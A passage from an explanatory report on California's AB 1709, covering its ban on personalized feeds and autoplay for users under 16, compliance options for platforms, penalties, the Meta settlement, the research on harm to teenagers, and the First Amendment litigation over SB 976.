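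The signal still poses privacy risks. The Act requires every developer in an app store to request it, not only those with addictive features, so the maker of a flashlight app will learn whether a user is under 13. A developer that requested the signal every day could also work out a child's exact birthday from the date the age bracket changed. The Act allows periodic requests. To prevent abuse, it relies on legal limits, including a ban on sharing the signal for other purposes.

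The objection is strongest where the signal is missing, as it will be for many older phones and browser visits in early 2027. A platform may then use face scans or the records it already keeps. Using existing records spares users a new request, but it works best for the companies that have tracked their users most closely. CCIA also warned that the rules could give companies an incentive to collect and combine user data unnecessarily. EPIC (2026), which also campaigns for privacy, nevertheless praised the proposed rules as protective of both privacy and speech.

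SB 976 requires platforms to delete age data, and the proposal also requires them to collect no more of it than they need for the check. The proposal may be too strict about how platforms can use the data. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the department that the proposal allows fewer uses than the statute does. SB 976 lets a platform use age information to comply with "another applicable law", while the proposed rule allows its use only for SB 976's own determination. Read literally, the rule would prevent a platform that had just established a user's age for SB 976 from using the same data for AB 1709, so the platform would have to collect it again.

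A platform could avoid many of these checks by leaving the personalized feed and autoplay off until a user asks for them, as EPIC urged legislators to require. Only users who asked would then need an age check. AB 1709 permits this design but doesn't require it, and a company that wants adults to keep using its feed has a reason to check every user's age instead.

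## What platforms must change for under-16s, and what a violation costs

Once a platform knows that a user is under 16, AB 1709 gives it two options. It can let the user have an account with every addictive feature removed, or it can allow no accounts for under-16s, in which case it must delete their existing accounts and the personal information attached to them. The company makes this choice, and neither the user nor a parent can require it to keep the account.

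### Keeping the accounts or deleting them

Deleting accounts takes less engineering, but the company loses part of its audience. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited Pew Research Center surveys in which 76% of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 61% TikTok and 55% Instagram. Those figures include 16- and 17-year-olds, whom AB 1709 doesn't affect. Still, a company that removes its 14-year-old users has to win them back two years later, when they may have settled on another app.

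Deleting a child's account doesn't end the platform's duties to her. If she watches without logging in, she still counts as a user, so the platform can't give her an addictive feed or autoplay. Once the platform has deleted a 14-year-old's personal information, as the law requires, it may have no record of her age, and if she opens a new account it has to start again from her phone's age signal.

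A child whose account is deleted could lose her photographs, messages and list of friends. The amendments the committee published in June don't require a platform to warn her first or give her time to download anything. A company that chooses to delete accounts could do both before January 1 at little cost.

The duties apply to each covered platform separately, so a company with several services can treat them differently. Meta, for instance, could keep under-16s on Instagram without the personalized feed and remove them from Threads, its service for short written posts.

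### The duty to take reasonable measures

A covered platform must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent under-16s from using accounts that offer an addictive feature. This duty goes beyond the ban on providing such features to a child, because it covers accounts that lawfully have them and that a child might get into. For example, a 13-year-old with an account without these features could open a second one by claiming to be 19, or log in with her brother's password.

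The June wording lists no measures. It doesn't specify how quickly a platform must act when a teacher reports a false age, whether it must search its existing accounts for children, or whether a small forum has to do as much as YouTube. The Attorney General could answer these questions by regulation. Until then, a court would probably ask what a careful company of similar size would have done.

Competitors' practices would be useful evidence. Meta has agreed with the states to strengthen the technology it uses to find teenagers who gave an adult birthday, according to Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). It will also count a teenager's time across several accounts when it detects that the accounts belong to the same person. A prosecutor could cite this to show that a large platform can look for second accounts, though it would be weaker evidence against a company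 with 20 employees.

Australia's law uses a similar phrase, "reasonable steps". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate committee that the number of under-16s still on Australian platforms had triggered investigations into major companies. If children get through, that is a reason to examine a platform's measures, but it doesn't prove the measures were unreasonable, since some 15-year-olds will get past almost any check that adults would accept.

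### A lawful app for a 14-year-old

Take a 14-year-old in Fresno whose phone sends the 13-to-15 age signal to a large video app. The app could offer her all of the following:

| Part of the app | A lawful design | What makes it lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Home page | The most-viewed videos in the country, in the same order for everyone | It uses no information about her, so it needs no exception |
| Followed accounts | Newest post first, with each video waiting for a tap | The exception for media by an author she asked to see |
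| Search | Results ranked by how well they match and how popular they are, with no record linking the search terms to her | The exception for search terms |
| Next video | The next episode in a creator's series, waiting for a tap | The exception for existing sequences |
| Messages | An inbox in any order | The exception for private communications |
| Safety filtering | Adult material removed because her phone signals that she is a minor | The exception for device signals |

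The home page would change the most. TikTok now opens on the For You feed. Without it, the app could open on videos from accounts the user follows, a general list of popular videos, or a selection that employees made for all younger users. A selection based on the user's age relies on the exception for device signals. New users follow nobody, so the platform would need to show them the popular list or the employees' selection to avoid an empty first screen.

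Apps often suggest accounts to follow based on a user's contacts or the friends of her friends. For a user under 16, a row of suggestions ranked this way is probably an addictive feed, because profile pictures and descriptions are images and text that other users share. A list of the most-followed accounts isn't an addictive feed, and she can always search for a classmate by name.

Many video sites show related videos next to the one that is playing. If the site picks them by the subject of that video, everyone who opens the page sees the same list, and the platform has used information about the video rather than the viewer. A prosecutor could argue that the site shows the viewer the list only because she opened the video, which is an interaction with someone else's media. That reading would make even a fixed list of links under a video unlawful, so a court would probably reject it. But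 if the site reorders the list based on what the viewer watched last week, the list is plainly an addictive feed.

PPC Land's *Google and Meta sue California over social media age restrictions law* describes two kinds of safety filtering on YouTube. YouTube age-restricts videos in categories such as nudity and graphic violence, and doesn't recommend them to users under 18. It also limits teenagers' repeated exposure to some videos that might be harmful in large numbers, such as those that idealize certain body types.

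The age limit can stay. YouTube only needs to know that the viewer is a minor, which the phone tells it. (The exception for device signals may not cover an age that YouTube learned from a face scan.)

YouTube can keep its limit on repetition if it applies the limit to the list of videos that all younger users see on the home page. For example, it could allow no more than one body-comparison video in any 20. It generally can't limit these videos based on what a particular user has already watched, because that would use the user's previous interactions.

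It is less clear whether the ban covers advertising. The definition of a feed covers media that users generated or shared, and AB 1709 defines a user as a natural person. Read literally, it may therefore let a platform use a 14-year-old's data to choose which companies' ads to show her, although other privacy laws limit this. If that reading holds, her account will earn the platform more without the feed than it might expect, and the platform will have more reason not to delete the account.

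### Who can sue, and for how much

Only the Attorney General or a local public prosecutor, such as a county's district attorney, can bring a case under AB 1709. That is a wider group than under SB 976, which only the Attorney General can enforce. A district attorney can file a case without waiting for the state.

Neither parents nor children can sue under AB 1709. A family whose child has been harmed may be able to sue under a separate bill Newsom signed that day, which Lecher reported makes social media companies liable for damages if their platforms harm a child. The family would have to show that the child was harmed, while a prosecutor under AB 1709 would only have to show that a child under 16 received a forbidden feature.

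A platform that knowingly breaks the law can owe up to $50,000 for each child affected, and a negligent one can owe up to $25,000. The figure for negligence is ten times the maximum under the Digital Age Assurance Act. If a platform gave 10,000 Californians under 16 a personalized feed, the most a court could award is:

- 10,000 × $50,000 = $500 million, if every violation was knowing
- 10,000 × $25,000 = $250 million, if every violation was negligent

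A real case could involve both. Suppose the platform had received the 13-to-15 signal for 1,000 of the children and ignored it, and had carelessly failed to notice the other 9,000. The maximum penalty would be $50 million plus $225 million, or $275 million.

The line between the two levels won't always be clear. A platform that receives a phone's age signal counts as knowing the user's age range. But if a faulty update switches the feed back on for those users over a weekend, the company could argue that it knew their age ranges but didn't know it was showing them the feed. That sounds more like negligence, unless an engineer reports the fault and nobody fixes it.

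The law bans addictive feeds for all users under 16, but it penalizes only knowing or negligent violations. For example, a 14-year-old boy might use a phone from his uncle that is still set to age 18. A platform that gives him an addictive feed breaks the law, but if nothing in its records clearly contradicted the phone's age signal, a prosecutor would struggle to prove negligence.

Actual awards could be far below the maximum because the law sets no minimum. When setting the amount, the court must consider the platform's size, the severity and length of the violation, and the platform's good-faith efforts to comply. A small video app that discovered a fault after three days, fixed it and reported it might pay $200 for each of the 10,000 children, or $2 million. A large company that left the feed on for a year because managers feared losing viewing time should expect an amount much closer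 to the maximum. Either company could also argue that a very large total violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines.

The law sets penalties "per affected minor," not per video or per day. A year of violations involving one girl therefore seems to justify a larger penalty within the $50,000 limit, not a new $50,000 for each day. It is less clear what happens if a platform gives her both a personalized feed and autoplay. A prosecutor could call these two violations, each with its own maximum. The better reading is one maximum per child, since the amounts are set per minor and the court already considers severity.

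How often the state sues will depend partly on money. Before the bill passed, the Department of Justice couldn't estimate what enforcing it would cost, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis. The committee expected any penalties to offset some of the cost. It also cited a warning that California's general fund faces deficits of around $35 billion a year from 2027–28. That gives the state a reason to start with a large platform and well-documented violations.

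### The e-Safety Advisory Commission

The governor appoints four of the seven members of the new e-Safety Advisory Commission, which gives advice and reports each year to the legislature and the governor. It can't fine a platform, write regulations or decide whether a company's measures are reasonable.

In the spring version of the bill, the subjects the commission was to study included age-checking technology, platforms' compliance, harmful design features, online safety laws elsewhere, and how the effects of age limits differ among groups of young people. Its yearly reports were to cover compliance rates, enforcement actions and proposed changes to the law. Legislators revised the commission's role in August, but it could still be useful on these subjects. For example, nobody yet knows whether 14-year-olds who lose the personalized feed will spend less time online or switch to an app too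 small to be covered.

Finding out how many children got past the checks would take data that mostly belongs to the companies. An advisory body has to rely on what the companies volunteer, what prosecutors obtain and what outside researchers can measure. Australia's eSafety Commissioner is in a much stronger position to find out because it is a regulator.

### What Meta agreed to change

The largest changes ahead for California teenagers come from a court settlement with Meta, not from AB 1709. California and other states sued Meta in October 2023, accusing it of designing Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use, misleading families about the risks, and illegally collecting data from children under 13. The trial began on August 18, 2026, and the two sides announced a settlement on August 26. The court entered judgment that day, so the agreement took effect on August 27, according to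 PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

The terms of the Meta settlement cover users under 18 in the participating states, and most of the terms last ten years. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta that requires design changes* gives four to six months for the new protections to reach teenagers, or between late December 2026 and late February 2027. Some protections may therefore arrive after AB 1709 takes effect.

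The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Meta's own announcement describe the main product changes. They overlap with AB 1709 less than one might expect:

| | Meta settlement | AB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | Under 18 | Under 16 |
| Personalized feed | On, unless the teenager or a parent chooses a feed without it | Forbidden |
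| Autoplay | On, unless the teenager or a parent turns it off | Forbidden |
| Daily time | Two hours across both apps, unless a parent lifts the limit | No limit |
| Overnight use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block | No limit |
| Notifications | Muted by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | No limit |
| Number of likes | Hidden | No rule |

The settlement also requires Meta to show teenagers a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, to ban image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Private messages stay available during the overnight block and after the two hours run out. An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Bonta said his office will seek to hold Meta in contempt of court if the company breaks the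 terms, Stocktonia reported.

For most of the day, the settlement restricts a 14-year-old's use of Instagram more than AB 1709 does. It is weaker on the two features that AB 1709 names, personalized feeds and autoplay. Meta will remind her from time to time that she can choose a feed without personalization, and a parent can require it. But if she dismisses the reminders and her parents never open the settings, she keeps both features for two hours a day.

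That would be unlawful in California from January 1, because AB 1709 has no exception for feeds with a time limit. It would probably also be a knowing violation. Meta places such users in teen accounts because it believes they are teenagers, and the age signal will distinguish those under 16 from those who are 16 or 17. Meta could cite the time limits and reminders as evidence of good faith, and a court might give them some weight in setting the amount, but Meta would still have provided the feature on purpose.

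The settlement should nevertheless make AB 1709 easier for Meta to obey. Meta already has to build an autoplay switch and a feed that its recommendation systems don't personalize. To comply in California, it could give users under 16 that feed with autoplay off and not let them change either setting. Both settings are needed because a date-ordered feed of followed accounts is exempt only if its videos don't start by themselves. Instagram's other tabs must also stop ranking posts by what the child has watched.

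### What the other companies have done

Meta's announcement urged TikTok and YouTube to accept the same terms, arguing that when one app restricts teenagers "they simply move to another". That is a fair point, and it is also an argument for a statute, which applies to every covered platform from the same day. Meta is suing to block AB 1709, which would set a common rule for under-16s in California, though a stricter one than Meta chose for itself.

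Meta values the settlement at about $18 billion over ten years, while Bonta's office put it at up to $17 billion. About $5.3 billion of Meta's total depends on YouTube and TikTok. For all of it to be released, each company must adopt a one-hour daily limit, an overnight block and age checks, and pay a matching amount. If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its overnight block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

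California's share of the settlement is between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. Under AB 1709, the maximum penalty for knowing violations involving 42,000 minors would also be $2.1 billion. The comparison is rough, because the settlement is a negotiated sum for years of alleged conduct and few courts would impose the maximum penalty. But it shows that AB 1709 gives prosecutors considerable leverage even against the largest companies.

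TikTok settled a case with Alabama over addictive features in September. In response to AB 1709, it said it already has numerous safety measures for children, the Associated Press reported. YouTube has age limits and limits on repeated exposure. None of these measures removes the personalized feed, and neither do the terms Meta wants its rivals to adopt. Even if YouTube and TikTok met every condition for releasing the $5.3 billion, they could still open a 14-year-old's app on a personalized feed, which AB 1709 forbids.

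## The evidence that personalized feeds harm teenagers

AB 1709 bans the personalized feed for users under 16, while Meta's settlement keeps the feed but limits the hours. Which approach protects teenagers better depends on whether the feed itself harms them. The legislature declared in the law's opening findings that platforms design these features to hold attention, that the features cause compulsive use in adolescents, and that compulsive use harms their mental health.

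There is good evidence that personalized feeds and autoplay hold attention, but less that they cause compulsive use, and researchers disagree sharply about how much harm follows. Most experiments on feeds have studied adults or users in general, and most studies of teenagers have measured social media use as a whole. Very little research covers the feeds of children under 16, which AB 1709 will change.

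### Do these features hold attention?

Researchers can test the effects of personalization by turning it off. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) and *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) describe experiments of this kind on TikTok. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) covers Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compares the ranked feed on X, formerly Twitter, with a chronological one.

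| Study | Participants | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *For you vs. for everyone* | 88 TikTok users | One week with the usual feed, then one with a less personalized feed | Fewer and shorter visits, more self-regulation, less enjoyment |
| Masciantonio and Gugushvili | 612 people in the EU | TikTok personalization off, in a two-week experiment | Less problematic use, no measurable effect on mental health |
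| *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* | Douyin users | Incentives to turn off personalization, or to stop using the app, for four weeks | Those who turned it off used Douyin less afterward and reported working or studying more efficiently |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Active X users in the US | Ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks | Moving from the chronological to the ranked feed raised engagement |

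The X experiment provides the best causal evidence because it assigned users to feeds at random. The study of 88 TikTok users had no control group, so part of the drop might have occurred because they were busier in the second week. An older experiment on Facebook and Instagram supports the same conclusion. Guess and colleagues gave adult users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, and reported in 2023 that these users spent much less time on the platforms, though their political attitudes hardly changed.

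*SwitchTube* goes against the pattern. Participants tried a video app in versions with and without recommendations, and spent the most time in the version without them. They stayed longer with each video they started, perhaps because they had searched for it. The app was a research prototype that nobody had spent years tuning to keep people watching, so this is weak evidence about TikTok. But it suggests that a 14-year-old limited to search and followed accounts might not watch less.

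The best evidence on autoplay comes from *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), which followed 76 Netflix users in the US. Compared with a control group, those who turned autoplay off watched 21 fewer minutes a day, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. They paused about 24 seconds longer between programs but came back to Netflix just as soon. Autoplay therefore seems to have lengthened sessions without bringing people back more often. The autoplay ban doesn't depend on whether a service shows users' posts, which Netflix doesn't.

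### Do they cause compulsive use?

Use is compulsive when a person keeps going despite wanting to stop or despite the trouble it causes. Longer use isn't necessarily compulsive, since a teenager who watches 20 more minutes of guitar lessons may be glad she did. Researchers usually measure compulsive use with questionnaires.

The two TikTok experiments suggest that personalization contributes. Turning it off reduced what Masciantonio and Gugushvili call problematic use, and participants in *For you vs. for everyone* reported more control over their use. They also enjoyed TikTok less, which fits YouTube's description of ranking as a way to satisfy users and the legislature's description of it as a trap about equally well.

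Neither experiment set out to study teenagers. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* did, with 269 Danes aged 13 to 17, whose phones logged their activity for six weeks. After two weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each teenager to one of three interruptions that appeared when they opened a social media app:

- A short wait cut daily use by 38.0% from its earlier level.
- A request to plan how long to stay cut it by 33.8%.
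- A prompt to reflect on the visit made no significant difference.

Many teenagers gave up before the app opened, which suggests that much of their use was habit. Those who got in stayed longer per visit. But the interruption came before anyone saw a feed, so the experiment can't show whether ranked videos or messages from friends created the habit.

Finding (h) in AB 1709, on the adolescent brain, is based on *Association of Habitual Checking Behaviors on Social Media* (Maza, Fox and colleagues, 2023). The study followed 169 students from three rural middle schools in North Carolina, with an average age of just under 13. The students reported once how often they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, and then had up to three yearly brain scans. During each scan they pressed a button as fast as they could after a cue. A fast press could earn a picture of a smiling teenager or avoid one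 of an angry teenager.

The researchers classed 56 students as habitual checkers, who checked more than 15 times a day, and 79 as nonhabitual, who checked each app less than once a day. At age 12, the habitual checkers' brains responded less to the cues in regions involved in emotion, motivation and self-control. Their response then grew each year, while the nonhabitual group's shrank. In one cluster of regions, the groups were 0.22 apart on the study's scale at age 12 and then moved by 0.11 and 0.12 a year in opposite directions, so the habitual checkers' response overtook the other group's at about age 13.

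This study can't show that checking changed anyone's brain. The groups already differed at the first scan, and Maza and colleagues acknowledge that the brain differences may have come first and made some students check more. They also suggest that growing sensitivity could help some teenagers navigate life online. The study measured checking rather than feed use, so a girl who opens Snapchat 20 times a day to answer her best friend counts as a habitual checker.

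Other brain research is inconclusive. The review *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain* describes a correlation between excessive social media use and less gray matter in the striatum, which helps process rewards, but a smaller striatum could as easily cause heavy use as result from it. The review also describes experiments in which "likes" activated reward regions in young people's brains, but many harmless pleasures do that too. Another review, *Navigating the Algorithm*, reports that some studies of screen use found no effect on how the brain is organized, and that researchers haven't established what causes what.

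Regulators have been more willing than researchers to blame particular features. The European Commission preliminarily found that infinite scroll and autoplay put TikTok's users into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. In California, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis quotes staff of the Senate's privacy committee, who called algorithmic feeds "the biggest and most central" of the features that worry researchers. They may be right, but none of these experiments compared the feed with notifications or like counts to see which contributes more to compulsive use among teenagers.

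### Does compulsive use harm mental health?

In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tracked addictive use of social media, phones and video games among 4,285 American children. The children were 10 years old on average when the study began and answered questionnaires about their use in three later years. Nearly a third showed increasingly addictive use of social media or phones from age 11.

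Children whose addictive use of social media increased were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behavior as those whose addictive use stayed low. (If the rate in the low group were 5 in 100, a figure chosen only for illustration, the rate in the increasing group would be about 11 in 100.) Children whose addictive use was high and then peaked were 2.39 times as likely as the low group to show it. Total screen time at the start of the study didn't predict any of the outcomes. This supports the legislature's focus on compulsion and counts somewhat against laws that only limit hours.

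But this study is observational, so it can't show that addictive use caused the suicidal behavior. A child who is being bullied, for example, may turn to her phone to escape and may also think about suicide. The study adjusted for other differences between the children, but it measured addictive use right up to the last year of data, so it couldn't track what happened afterward. The results for video games also complicate the case against feeds. Children with highly addictive gaming had the largest excess of symptoms such as anxiety and depression, and most games have nothing like the For You feed.

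The Assembly privacy committee's April analysis cites many studies of time spent on social media. One study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds compared those who used social media more than five hours a day with those who used it less than three. Depressive symptoms were higher among the heavier users, by 50% for girls and 35% for boys. In another study, of more than 2,300 British students, those who used social media more than three hours a day at age 11 or 12 were more likely to have developed symptoms of depression by ages 13 to 15. Because the heavy use came first, depression is less likely to have caused it, though trouble at home could still have caused both.

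Across all teenagers, the average link between social media use and lower well-being is small. The committee reported correlations of 0.10 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that differences in use are associated with only 1% to about 2% of the variation in well-being. Committee staff replied that the correlation between lead exposure and children's IQ is 0.11, and governments still acted on lead. A small correlation can matter when the exposure is common and the harm is real. But researchers have much better evidence of how lead damages the brain, so the comparison doesn't show that social media is harmful.

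Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that the data show correlation at most. She thinks hardship, violence, discrimination, isolation and the opioid epidemic better explain why so many teenagers are anxious and depressed. The committee answered that the rise in these problems began suddenly in the early 2010s, appeared in many countries and affected girls more than boys. This is a good answer to explanations specific to the US, such as opioids, but a weaker one to the possibility that several causes acted at once.

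### What quitting experiments can and can't show

Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges provides some of the best causal evidence in the committee's analysis. Researchers compared campuses that already had the site with those that did not yet have it, and found that its arrival was associated with a 9% increase in depression and a 12% increase in anxiety. However, the students were mostly adults, and Facebook reached them between 2004 and 2006, before it introduced its news feed. If the site harmed them, it did so without a ranked feed, perhaps by making it easier to compare themselves with one another.

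Newer experiments ask people to quit social media or cut back for a few weeks. In their letter supporting AB 1709, Jonathan Haidt and Ravi Iyer cited one in which limiting use to an hour a day for three weeks reduced depression, anxiety and sleep problems. Sceptics point out that the effects in such trials are usually small. One reason may be that participants don't manage to cut back much. ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026) describes a study of young adults in which more than half of the participants didn't meet a one-hour limit on any of 21 days, and only two met it every day.

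Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that these trials might miss most of the harm even if every participant complied. They mostly test what happens when an adult who has used social media for years stops for a few weeks, whereas Haidt's theory is about a whole generation of children joining. A girl who quits alone is still in the collective trap that Haidt and Iyer described, because her classmates still plan their weekends on Instagram. She may also still compare herself with others in ways she learned online. She might therefore feel no better, or feel worse, even if the whole class would be happier without Instagram.

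This argument matters for AB 1709 because the law removes the feed from every child under 16 on the same day, so the law could help more than a trial on scattered individuals would suggest. But Felton answers an objection to the theory without proving the theory itself, and declines to endorse it in full. If small trials can't measure the effect of everyone changing at once, they also can't show that the effect would be good.

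Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue in a World Happiness Report chapter that social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to change whole populations. Finding (k) in AB 1709 closely matches the chapter's title. They separate the question of whether social media is safe for children today from the question of its role in the rise of mental illness since the early 2010s. According to the abstract, they conclude that social media does harm on a large scale and contributed substantially to that rise.

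The safety argument is more useful for defending AB 1709 because it doesn't depend on explaining a decade of statistics. The historical argument offers little support for restricting feeds in particular. Instagram showed posts in date order until 2016, several years after teenage depression began to rise, so its personalized ranking can't have started the trend, though it could have worsened it later.

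### Teenagers who benefit, and why the kind of platform matters

For some teenagers, no social media at all may be worse than a moderate amount. The committee's analysis cites a three-year study of more than 100,000 Australian adolescents, in which moderate users had better well-being than both heavy users and non-users. By late adolescence, boys who used no social media were at greater risk than the heaviest users. This study is also observational, so it can't show that avoiding social media caused the difference. Boys with few friends, for example, have less reason to use it.

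The Douyin experiment has a stronger design and offers some support. Participants who stopped using the app ended up with worse mental health, which surprised the researchers. The abstract reports no such decline among those who kept the app but turned off personalization. One experiment on a Chinese app is limited evidence for a law, but it favors the legislature's decision in July to replace the account ban with a ban on features.

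Survey data in the World Happiness Report point in the same direction. In Latin America, people who use platforms designed for social connection tend to be happier, while heavy users of platforms with algorithmically curated content tend to be less happy. Of the survey evidence, this most closely matches the distinction AB 1709 makes, though unhappy people may also be more likely to choose an app that doesn't require friends.

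AB 1709 lets users under 16 follow accounts and search, but that doesn't preserve every benefit of personalized feeds. A gay 14-year-old in a small town may not know what to search for, and a recommendation might have helped him find other people like him.

The same mechanism can also lead teenagers to dangerous content, even without compulsive use. For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), researchers set up accounts for fictional French teenagers and signaled an interest in sadness or mental health struggles. TikTok's For You feed then led the accounts into depressive content. Tests like this isolate the feed and show what it will recommend, but they can't show how the videos affect real teenagers or how many see them.

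### What the companies' own documents add

Companies can run experiments that outsiders can't, and leaks and lawsuits have made some of the results public. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Meta's internal research concluded that Instagram made "body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". In their 2023 complaint against Meta, states cited another internal study, in which 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 said that other people's Instagram posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week, compared with 14.6% of boys.

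These surveys recorded what users believed about themselves. Outsiders would have trouble reaching so many young Instagram users, and the results gave Meta reason to worry. But a girl who feels worse after seeing a classmate's holiday photographs might feel the same way in a chronological feed.

Two of Meta's internal projects tested interventions. In Project Mercury, a randomized experiment, people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. In Project Daisy, hiding like counts reduced negative comparison among teenagers. Both accounts come from Haidt and Iyer's letter, which argues for the bill. Mercury tested leaving the apps entirely, and its participants knew they had left, so some may have felt better because they expected to. Daisy tested a feature that AB 1709 doesn't regulate.

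Emails, test results and testimony are most useful as evidence that managers wanted teenagers to stay longer and knew about the risks. An experiment on X can show that a ranked feed raises engagement, but it can't show what managers intended or knew. One former social media executive described features designed to "give you a little dopamine hit". Such evidence can persuade a jury. In 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found that the negligent design of Instagram and YouTube was a substantial factor in one young woman's mental distress, and awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. They agreed that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and algorithmic curation had made her condition worse.

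A verdict about one plaintiff can't establish what the same features do to most 14-year-olds. She encountered all four features together, and the jury didn't have to decide how she would have fared with only a chronological feed. Lawyers pick the documents for a trial, so those documents aren't a random sample of a company's research. An independent researcher with access to all of Meta's experiments might find stronger or weaker evidence against the feed than the public record contains.

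### Trials on teenagers

Trials on teenagers are only now getting under way, and they test limits on time. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tested three restrictions with 309 families of 13- to 17-year-olds for a month and interviewed them before and after (*Social media restriction pilots*, 2026). An overnight curfew brought the clearest improvements in sleep, while daytime use stayed much the same. Teenagers limited to 15 minutes a day per app were often angry, and many switched to other devices and platforms. Interviews can show how a rule works in a household but can't measure its effect on depression. AB 1709 has no curfew, so the sleep results don't apply to it.

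A larger British study, the IRL Trial, will measure mental health among 12- to 15-year-olds. Lightfoot and Lewer (2026), in *Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s*, said it would launch in September 2026, with results expected in spring or summer 2027. A researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* called it the world's first trial of social media limits among healthy teenagers. The trial tests time limits and curfews, so it won't isolate the effect of personalized feeds. Australia's age limit won't isolate that effect either, because children there lose their accounts but can still watch recommended videos without logging in.

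AB 1709 could produce better evidence than any of these studies. Researchers could compare Californians just under 16, who are due to lose personalized feeds in January 2027, with those just over 16. They could also compare 14-year-olds in California with 14-year-olds in a state without such a law. They would need the platforms' records to know who actually lost the feeds.

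## Whether a personalized feed is speech: the rulings on the 2024 law

Evidence that personalized feeds harm teenagers matters much more in court if the First Amendment applies to those feeds. If a feed isn't speech, and restricting it doesn't burden anyone else's speech, California needs only a rational reason for its rules, and the research is easily enough to provide one. If a feed is speech, the state has to prove much more. Courts have considered this question in two rounds of lawsuits against SB 976, the 2024 law that requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving a minor a personalized feed. In both rounds, the challengers failed to win a preliminary injunction against the feed rules.

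### What the Supreme Court left open in *Moody*

Both sides start from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove, label or demote users' posts. NetChoice, the industry association that later challenged SB 976, argued that these choices were the platforms' own speech.

A majority of the justices agreed, as far as content moderation goes. Facebook and YouTube, for example, have rules against posts that support Nazi ideology, and they express a judgment when they keep such posts out of their main feeds. A state can't replace that judgment with its own idea of a fair balance of views. But the justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the two laws covered.

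In a footnote, the majority said it did not address "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", which give people what they appear to want and apply no standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that human judgment may be too remote when software simply shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two other justices, stressed that the First Amendment protects a compilation only if it is itself expressive.

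Large platforms both moderate and personalize, so the companies rely on what *Moody* says about moderation, while California relies on the footnote.

### NetChoice's challenge

NetChoice sued on November 12, 2024, to stop SB 976 from taking effect on January 1, 2025. Judge Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on December 31. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) blocked three parts of the law and left the rest in place. Davila warned that the schedule had left little time to develop evidence, so later evidence could change the result in either direction.

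Davila first blocked the ban on notifications to minors at night and during school hours. A notification is plainly speech, so the state had to justify the limits. They applied to notifications on any topic, so Davila used intermediate scrutiny, and he accepted that protecting children's health is an important interest. The limits failed because they covered too little. ESPN could wake a child at 1 a.m. with the news that her team had won a championship, but Facebook couldn't send her the same news. The state had not shown why one message would disturb her sleep more than the other.

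Davila also blocked the control that lets parents set hours for notifications and access, because he thought it duplicated the notification limits. Its default settings include a limit that would keep minors off a platform between midnight and 6 a.m., so that limit won't apply in 2027 unless a court lifts the injunction.

The third part, the duty to publish yearly figures on minors and parental consent, forces companies to speak on a particular topic, so Davila applied strict scrutiny. He saw no way that publishing the figures would protect children.

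He did not block the feed rules. Because NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, it had to show that most of the feeds SB 976 covers are expressive, but it had offered little evidence about how those feeds work.

NetChoice appealed, and the Ninth Circuit blocked enforcement of the entire law while it considered the appeal. On September 9, 2025, a three-judge panel upheld most of Davila's order in an opinion by Nelson.

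NetChoice had also argued that the feed rules were unconstitutional as applied to its members, but the panel agreed with Davila that it lacked standing to make that claim. An association can sue on its members' behalf only if the court doesn't need the members to take part. NetChoice has more than 100 members, but it named only six platforms that it thought the law covered and described how three of them work. Nelson reasoned that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more closely it carries out people's editorial directions, and that one that merely gives users what they seem to want probably isn't expressive. To judge each member's feed, a court needs evidence from the company that runs it.

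The facial challenge failed for a related reason. Suppose SB 976 covers 1,000 feeds and NetChoice proves that three of them are expressive. The court still wouldn't know whether the other 997 are, so it couldn't tell whether the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Nelson conceded that under current doctrine, it may be unrealistic to expect anyone challenging a law about the whole internet to prove this.

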